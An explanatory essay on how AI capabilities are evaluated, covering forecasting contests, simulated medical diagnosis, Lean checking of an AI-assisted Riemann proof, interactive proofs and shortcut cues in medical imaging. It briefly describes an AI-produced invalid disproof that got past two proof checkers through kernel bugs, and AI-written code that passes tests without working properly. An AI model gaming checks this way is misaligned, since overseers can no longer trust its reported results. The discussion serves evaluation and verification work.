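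Luck can matter a lot even near the top. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows that on 20 August Mantic's system was fifth in the summer cup with 533 points, while another bot led with 661. Mantic won a few weeks later. A ranking that changes this much near the end is a poor guide to which of the leading few is best. The evidence that Mantic's system is very good comes partly from other contests. Booth (2025), in *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future*, reported that it came eighth in the previous summer's cup, which had 60 questions.

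An evaluator who has run many tests can also demand stronger evidence from each. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) applied this to ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people whom Tetlock and others have identified by their unusually accurate records. On some questions, ForecastBench shows the systems the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the event. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, so a simple correction lowers the 5% significance threshold for each to about 1 in 10,000. After this correction, none of the forecasters had beaten the price they were shown, and 442 had scored worse than it. A correction this strict can miss real skill, so it is better to test the winner again on new questions.

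### Where AI forecasters stand

Forecasts suit this kind of testing because they can be scored by a rule that rewards honesty. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30 and forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Exaggeration therefore worsens the score on average, though it can still help in a contest where only first place matters.

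A forecaster's score also depends on how hard the questions are. A weather forecaster in Las Vegas can be right about nine days out of ten by always predicting dry weather. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Evaluators therefore compare forecasters on the same questions.

Metaculus, the company behind the cup, has done this in a separate series of contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots, also combined as a team, by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, so the bots have improved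 very quickly.

The individual results favour people more. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, even though there were 274 bots and therefore many more chances for a bot to reach the top places by luck. The way Metaculus chooses the bot team may also help the bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the team in the spring contest consisted of the bots that finished in the top ten of the leaderboard. If their ranking depended partly on questions that the professionals also answered, the bots' team score includes some of the luck that got them selected.

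Superforecasters and the best specialised AI systems score almost the same on ForecastBench. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and the average person 62.8. Someone who is certain about everything and always right would score 100, and someone who always says 50% would score 50. Before any adjustment for difficulty, the score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. Someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, so both the superforecasters and the AI systems are far from perfect.

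The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the result in July 2026. But as Harford explains, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems rely on market prices and so follow the market when it overreacts to news. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but Dominus's finding supports its concern about questions that come with a market price.

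The best AI forecasters are therefore superhuman if the baseline is the average person. They are about level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and one contest win does not show that they are better. Two years ago, AI forecasters were clearly behind in the same kinds of contest. The contests made this progress measurable without anyone having to decide whether the AI's reasoning sounded convincing.

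A forecaster's success on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

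Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. On average, it predicted that advances would come nine and a half months later than they did.

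The 49% score may not mean that the models cannot forecast science, because GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances published before its training data ended, where it might have read the answer. Something besides the difficulty of prediction must be lowering the scores, and the wording of the questions may be part of it. Many of the claims whose correct answer is "no" are altered versions of a real finding. In one example, the real and altered versions differ only in whether a drug strengthens the effect of opioids in mice. People might also score close to chance on these questions.

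### Diagnosing patients on paper

In October 2026 Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had outperformed physicians. It has AI models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. Park's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

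These differences are too large for luck to explain, but the baseline matters more. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, identifies the baseline as generalist doctors, and Park cites the criticism that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or to teams. The study shows that the system is better than individual generalists at these cases, but not that it is better than the best expert or team.

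The cases were also simulated, so nobody treated a patient on the system's advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. The system and the physicians scored points by naming the expected diagnosis. This answer key was probably a good one, because the journal's cases usually end with a confirmed diagnosis. But when a contestant orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the simulation has to respond without any record of what the test would have found. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which could show whether better diagnoses lead to better health.

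### Advice that nobody follows

A study with real patients can still fail to measure a system properly if doctors are free to ignore it. Suppose a program and the doctors recommend the same treatment for 90 patients out of 100, and the doctors follow their own judgement for the other ten. Every patient then gets the treatment the doctors wanted, so the results will be the same whether the program's ten rejected recommendations were good or bad. Manheim's example is the extreme case, in which the doctors reject the program's best recommendations.

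The solution is to randomly assign patients to the program's recommendation or the doctors' when the two differ, provided both are safe enough for an ethics committee to accept. Suppose they differ for 10% of patients, and that among those patients the program's choice would cure 60% and the doctors' choice 50%. Detecting this difference takes about 780 patients, with the same significance level and power as in the chess example, and finding them means screening about 7,800. Randomising all patients would dilute the difference to one percentage point, because the other 90% would get the same treatment either way, and the trial would need about 78,000 patients.

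Forecasts that depend on a decision have the same problem. A government might ask how a new law would affect crime. Nobody can score the answer unless the law passes, and even then nobody sees what would have happened without it. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying such questions with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to observe its effect directly. The experiment can show whether a system understands the difference between conditional and ordinary questions. It can't show how accurately the system would forecast the effects of a real law, because a game is easier to forecast than a country.

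### Slow results and substitutes for them

Some results come too late to be useful. People choosing a plan to prevent wars over the next fifty years must decide before they can see whether it works. Evaluators can't solve this by testing a current model on the past fifty years, because its training data covers what happened. They can measure how quickly a system's accuracy falls between one-month and one-year forecasts and extrapolate from that, but the trend may change at any point beyond one year.

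When the real goal takes too long to measure, evaluators usually score an earlier result that tends to go with it. This is risky when the system can raise the score without advancing the goal. Consider an investment program that sells earthquake insurance in a region with a 2% chance of a major earthquake each year. It has a 74% chance of collecting premiums for 15 years without a disaster, and over that period its profits would be large and steady and its information ratio excellent. Yet it may have no skill, and one earthquake could cost more than it ever earned. To catch this, an evaluator has to estimate what the program would lose in a future earthquake, which again requires somebody to judge its methods.

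People can also choose the wrong measure without anyone gaming it. AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie in 2017 by half a point, the smallest possible margin. It was built to maximise its chance of winning and would give up ten points of territory to make a win slightly safer, so anyone who judged strength by the margin of victory would have wrongly thought the players were almost equal. Wins are the right measure because, under the rules of Go, a win by half a point counts as much as any other.

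For many tasks there are no such rules. Parents, teachers and employers want different things from a school, and they may notice some of what they want only when it is missing. If an AI system designed a school that was better than any existing one in ways nobody had thought to measure, the school's exam results might be ordinary. An evaluator could ask former pupils twenty years later whether they would choose the same school again, but their answers would be opinions, and most of the pupils would have no other school to compare it with.

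## Checking proofs and solutions that nobody understands

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm this with 108 single-digit multiplications and a good deal of adding. Someone who looked for the smaller factor by trying 2, 3, 5 and the other primes in order would need more than ten million divisions. (Cole had a better method, but reportedly still spent three years of Sundays on it.)

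The two factors are a certificate: anyone can check them by multiplying, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found them. A persuasive explanation would not make a wrong pair of factors give the right product. An evaluator with a certificate does not need an expert judge or years of results. But a missing certificate proves very little. If a system fails to factor a number, the number may be prime, or the system may not have searched enough.

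### How a computer checks a proof

In principle, checking a mathematical proof can be as mechanical as multiplying. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ". For example, if the list already contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the next line can be "n is even". A program can check that line by matching the first statement to the condition in the second, symbol for symbol, without using the meaning of "even".

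Even short proofs become enormous in this form, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish one. A *proof assistant* is software that handles the detail. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, whose logic differs from Hilbert's but is just as mechanical. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks every step. Lean's creator, de Moura, illustrates this in *Lean* with a proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the proof must supply a value of k. The kernel accepts k = 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and rejects k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

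Translating a real proof into Lean used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years and was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

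### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except the easily found ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros describe how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model.

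Alpöge released the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted about 17 million lines, with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that number a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

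Volunteers needed about a day to check the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. A conventional proof can take far longer to assess. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that one expert had already been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

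The volunteers made four checks from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier.

**Is it the right statement?** The kernel will check a proof of any statement, so people have to read the code to confirm that it states the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because natural numbers in Lean include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse. If the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis had covered only numbers with real part greater than 1, where the zeta function has no zeros, a few lines would have proved it, and the kernel would have accepted them.

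Alpöge used the two-line statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted. Other statements are much harder to vet. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that the code correctly defines the most exotic of these groups.

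Readers can also assume the code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. The written proof can also differ from the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof beside it. The theorem stands, but the Lean check is no reason to trust the written proof. Torres points out that Alpöge's release avoids this problem because it has no written proof.

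**Does the code compile?** Until other people have compiled the library in Lean, they have only its author's word that it compiles, and a gap anywhere in its 17 million lines would go unnoticed. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

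Dozens of people compiled the Riemann library and got identical copies of the exported proof. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, published a log of his checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 modules (the library's separate files) compiled without errors.

A file that Lean accepts may not prove the intended statement. The final theorem could have the right name while another file in the library defines the zeta function differently. An author can also leave a gap on purpose, since Lean allows the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. It also allows new axioms, so an author could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then derive it in one step.

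To rule this out, the volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library. Sutherland's log also shows that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copies of the Mathlib files are byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

**Do independent checkers accept the proof?** Lean itself could accept an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately in a different programming language.

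De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof. Nanoda inspected that part, but a week-old version had a different bug that let the error through. An honest mistake would very rarely trigger both bugs. An AI that keeps trying until something passes is much more likely to trigger both, so two checkers protect against it less than their separate origins suggest. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had read a report of the nanoda bug.

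Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

Better checkers existed by the time of the Riemann proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. Some doubt remains because Lean's own kernel checked con-leche's proof, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also make it give wrong results, so Lean now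 includes con-ron, a translation of con-leche built with different software.

Nanoda accepted the exported Riemann proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Lean's kernel had accepted every module separately but was still checking the whole export on 22 November. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron returned no result because they could not handle one construction in the proof.

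Exporting the Riemann proof also mattered, because Nanoda and con-leche read it from a plain data file, so tricks hidden in the source code could not affect them. Sutherland had compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, had used a bug in that version, outside the kernel, to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem as checked.

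### What the checks leave open

The kernel checks whether a proof is correct, not how difficult it is, so it would confirm a proof that 7 is prime just as it would confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The length of a proof is no guide to its difficulty either. When the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, the code came to about 500,000 lines, and pruning later reduced it to 200,000. Alpöge expects most of his 17 million lines to turn out to be unnecessary.

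The checks also don't show who did the work. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to adapt a method that had already solved an easier version of the problem. But Alpöge, a professional number theorist, guided the work, which by his timeline ran from 6 October to 16 November. The proof is excellent evidence that Alpöge and Claude together could do what no mathematician or team had done since 1859, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

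Anthropic had earlier asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That attempt failed, but it raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Alpöge's guidance, a better model or more computing could explain the difference between the two attempts. To separate these, an evaluator would have to give one model the same problem with and without an expert's help. The problem would have to be new, because the Riemann proof is now public.

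We also don't know how far the ability extends. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Both views can be true, since nobody can definitely test a wedding plan. If Yudkowsky is right, AI will improve fastest in the fields where evaluators can most easily see the improvement, and its record there will be a poor guide to its ability in other fields.

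### Why a famous problem is good evidence

Nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to know that the Riemann hypothesis was at least very hard to prove. Mathematicians had tried and failed since 1859, for reasons unrelated to AI. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true, and there was a million-dollar prize for proving it.

The number of years a problem has been open matters less than how hard people have tried to solve it. A question can stay open for a century because nobody cared about the answer. Selecting results afterwards can also mislead, as it can in forecasting contests. A company that tries hundreds of open problems and publishes its successes will tend to publish the ones that happened to suit AI. This objection applies much less to the Riemann hypothesis because, as Yudkowsky says, people have been naming it in advance for decades as the result to watch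 for.

Few people expected the proof so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any more of them would be solved by the end of 2026.

Even a brilliant proof will attract no notice if nobody has heard of the theorem. Alpöge's library has some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and the checkers accepted the proof of every one. A few of them might have made a mathematician's career if people had already been asking whether they were true, but nobody can yet say which. An evaluator who suspected that one of them was hard could publish the statement without its proof and see how long experts and other AI systems took to prove it. This would work only if people cared enough to attempt a proof, and they will not care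 about most of the 819,000.

### An algorithm that people soon understood

In October 2026 AI systems overturned a belief about *3-SAT*, a puzzle in which each of n switches can be on or off. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition in a list. One condition might be that switch 1 is on, switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on. A setting that meets them all is a certificate, since anyone can check it against the conditions one by one. But there are 2ⁿ settings to search.

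In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis*, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than 0. Many other results in computer science assumed that they were right. OpenAI published a refutation with a Lean proof, followed by Anthropic with *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main term in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

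2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Timing this algorithm against others would probably never have revealed the discovery. Suppose that logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O is 1. With 65,536 switches, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the exponent is n × 4/4 = n, which is no better than trying every setting. The exponent falls to n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, a 78-digit number. The advance is real, but it concerns how the running time grows as puzzles get ever larger, which only a proof could establish.

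According to its label, people understood "some parts" of Anthropic's paper, but simpler proofs soon followed. Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted one by 28 October. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave a proof of only 18 pages, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass had used ChatGPT extensively but said that the main ideas were their own.

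The short proofs let experts judge the idea as well as the certificate. They may also make the discovery look easier than it was. Specialists can follow those 18 pages, but nobody had written them in 27 years. However, many researchers had built on the hypothesis and probably few were trying to refute it, so those 27 years are weaker evidence of difficulty than the long effort to solve Riemann's problem.

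Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The Riemann proof came last and will take longer to absorb. Whether a proof is correct is a separate question from whether it is worth much before anyone understands it.

### Fields without certificates

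Most work comes without a certificate that would let someone check it quickly. Nobody knows a short way to confirm that a move in Go is the best one, because that depends on every way the game could continue. There is no way to prove that a medical treatment or a government budget is the right one. Computer scientists have devised interactive proofs for some problems without short certificates. In these, a weak checker questions a strong solver, but they too require a precisely stated problem.

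A test suite is a partial certificate for software. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes one for a standard practice project, a copy of a blogging website. The tests send requests to the program, check the replies, and click through the site in a real browser. If a program passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1 in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. This gives little assurance if an attacker can choose the input. An AI system that has seen the tests may also write a program that passes them but does nothing else properly. Programmers can go further and prove that a program meets its specification, but then people have to get the specification right, just as they had to state the Riemann hypothesis correctly.

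Engineers can test a strange design for an aircraft wing in a simulation without understanding why the shape works. The result is only as accurate as the simulation's model of air. A system that tries millions of shapes will tend to find the ones for which the model is wrong, much as Kumar's false disproof got through gaps in two checkers. Testing a prototype in a wind tunnel avoids this problem because the air is real, but it costs far more, and an afternoon of testing will not reveal that the wing cracks after twenty years.

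## Testing whether a system sees differences that people cannot

A judge can test whether a system detects a difference that the judge cannot see, even when the system's answers come without a certificate. In the usual illustration, a red ball and a green ball look identical to a colour-blind judge, and he doubts a friend who says that their colours differ.

He holds one ball in each hand and shows them to her. Then he tosses a coin where she cannot see it, and swaps the balls behind his back if it lands heads. He shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can be right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical. Her chance of guessing right in all k rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

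The judge never learns which ball is red, but he can mark his friend's answers because he knows, without seeing the colors, whether he swapped the balls. He flips a coin to decide whether to swap because people who try to swap at random tend to fall into patterns, which the friend could learn.

A real test of this kind took place around 1920 at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Muriel Bristol, who studied algae, turned down a cup of tea from the statistician Ronald Fisher because she preferred the milk to go in first. Fisher said the order could not affect the taste, and a colleague suggested testing her. In the design Fisher later published, the taster gets eight cups in random order, knows that four had the milk first, and has to pick out those four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a taster who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right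 four. Bristol reportedly got all eight cups right.

A longer test can detect a real but imperfect ability. With eight cups, the taster must get every cup right to pass. If she confuses one cup of each kind, she still has six right, but a guesser does at least that well 17 times in 70 (24%). With twelve cups, six of each kind, there are 924 possible choices, and a guesser gets at least ten cups right only 4% of the time.

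### Interactive proofs

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same idea to solve a problem about graphs. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. The right renumbering is a certificate that they are isomorphic. Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because someone has to rule out every renumbering, and there are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to renumber 30 points.

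Take two graphs with six points each. Graph A is a ring, with lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. Graph B is two separate triangles, with lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4. Both have six lines, and two lines meet at every point, so a checker who only counts lines finds no difference. A solver claims that the graphs are not isomorphic, and they play this game:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
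2. The checker renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the solver the new list of lines.
3. The solver answers A or B, and the checker compares the answer with the coin.

Suppose the coin picks B, and the points 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 become 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. The checker sends the lines 1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–5, 3–5 and 2–3. The solver follows the lines from 1 to 4 to 6 and returns to 1 after three steps. Going around a ring of six would take six steps, so the solver answers B.

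Suppose the solver's claim is false, and both graphs are rings of six with different numbering. After a random renumbering, every version of the ring is equally likely, whichever graph the checker started with. The list therefore contains no information about the coin, and even a solver with unlimited computing power would be right only half the time. The renumbering removes every difference between the graphs except the one the claim is about. The test with the balls lacks this guarantee, because one ball might have a scratch that the judge has missed.

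Anyone can do the solver's job with six points, but with thousands it may take an enormous amount of computing. The checker still only has to toss a coin and renumber a list.

This exchange is an *interactive proof*. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that a weak checker can test, without trusting the solver, any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need billions of years. For example, a solver could convince a checker that the player to move can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, even if the checker cannot play well.

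The method turns the claim into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the solver gives the wrong polynomial and the checker tests it at a number chosen at random from a million options, the chance that it passes is at most three in a million.

A checker can verify the work of a far stronger solver, as long as someone can state the claim formally. Nobody knows how to formally state a claim like "This patient would do better on another drug".

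### Sex in photographs of the eye

Evaluators can run a blind test on differences that people cannot see if somebody has recorded the right answers. The best-known examples are two older studies of medical images.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They then tested whether the networks could tell the sex of 12,026 other patients from the British health study UK Biobank and 999 from the American eye-screening service EyePACS. The networks scored an *AUC* of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC is the score on a blind discrimination test with pairs. It is the chance that, given one man and one woman picked at random, the network rates the man's photograph as more likely to be a man's. Guessing would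 score 0.5.

The network also estimated the ages of the UK Biobank patients with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the average age for everyone. It was much worse at recognising smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

Poplin and colleagues compared these scores with chance because no baseline existed for reading such facts from a retina. They did not ask eye doctors to try. The test patients also came from the same two sources as the training patients, so the study did not show how well the networks would do on patients from other sources.

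Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, wrote that nobody had replicated the result for sex by June 2020. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reported a program trained on 175,825 UK Biobank photographs. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its accuracy as 86.5% on UK Biobank patients and 78.6% on patients from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 from 135,667 photographs of a mixed group of clinic patients. The ability is real, but these later programs did less well on unfamiliar or more varied patients than the original 0.97 suggests.

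It is less clear what the networks detect. Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that most influenced each prediction, and for sex the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Munk and colleagues' results also pointed to the disc, but Korot and colleagues' results pointed to the fovea, the spot we use for reading. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study on the Japanese island of Kumejima, describes the specific features as still elusive, even with such maps.

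People may be able to see some of those features. Dieck and colleagues were replying to a paper by Yamashita and others on factors that people could use to tell sex from these photographs. Eye doctors had never had a reason to look for these factors, since they can usually tell a patient's sex without a retinal photograph.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested whether networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays of about 209,000 people in three collections. The AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 when training and test patients came from the same collection, and still between 0.91 and 0.98 when they came from different ones. Networks also did well on chest CT scans and neck X-rays.

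Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social rather than a biological category, so they looked for other differences between the groups that could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Age, sex, disease and build together gave at most 0.65. The networks also did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, later called this kind of ability "superhuman", according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The claim compares the networks with radiologists, but the study did not test any. It cites a widespread, mostly unspoken belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible. Radiologists probably cannot come close to the networks' accuracy, but testing them on a few hundred X-rays would have shown whether they can.

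Later work tried to find out what the networks were using to identify race. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. From these counts alone, a program could distinguish Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77. With whole images, the AUC was 0.99 even when every X-ray came from the same model of scanner with similar exposure settings, so differences in scanner model or exposure do not explain the result.

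*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) showed how a program can appear to recognise race from ultrasound videos of the heart while detecting something else. A network trained at one hospital could tell patients' sex at another with an AUC of 0.85, but its AUCs for race there were only 0.63 to 0.71.

They then changed the mix of patients. With equal numbers of men and women in each group, the network's AUC for telling White patients from others was 0.57. The AUC rose as they made the White group more male and the other group more female. When all the White patients were men and all the others were women, it came close to 0.84, the network's AUC for telling men from women. Unbalancing the racial groups hardly affected the network's ability to recognise sex.

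This does not show that the X-ray networks were doing the same thing, because age and sex predicted race poorly in Gichoya and colleagues' data. But other studies also suggest that anatomy is not the cue. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), a program predicted race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart, but did poorly when the images were cropped tightly around the heart. In *RadDiff* (2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues built an AI system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ, and concluded from its output that networks distinguish racial groups by how the images were taken. This evidence is weak because the system's first description matched the known difference in only 47% of test cases. The X-ray networks clearly detect something correlated with recorded race, but nobody has established what it is.

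### Accidental cues

Unexpected cues are common in medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that programs have used, including the maker of an MRI scanner, ink marks on the skin near a mole, and the letters that show which side of an X-ray is left. Another is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A program that detects the tube can seem to diagnose collapsed lungs, but it will miss patients nobody has treated yet. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes programs for COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

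A program can score well on a test of cancer detection without being able to detect cancer. Suppose an evaluator shows it pairs of scans, one from a patient who later developed cancer and one from a patient who did not, and asks which is which. Hospital A supplied 80% of the cancer scans and 20% of the healthy ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. If the program can recognise the hospital, it will usually be right when it picks the scan from A over one from B.

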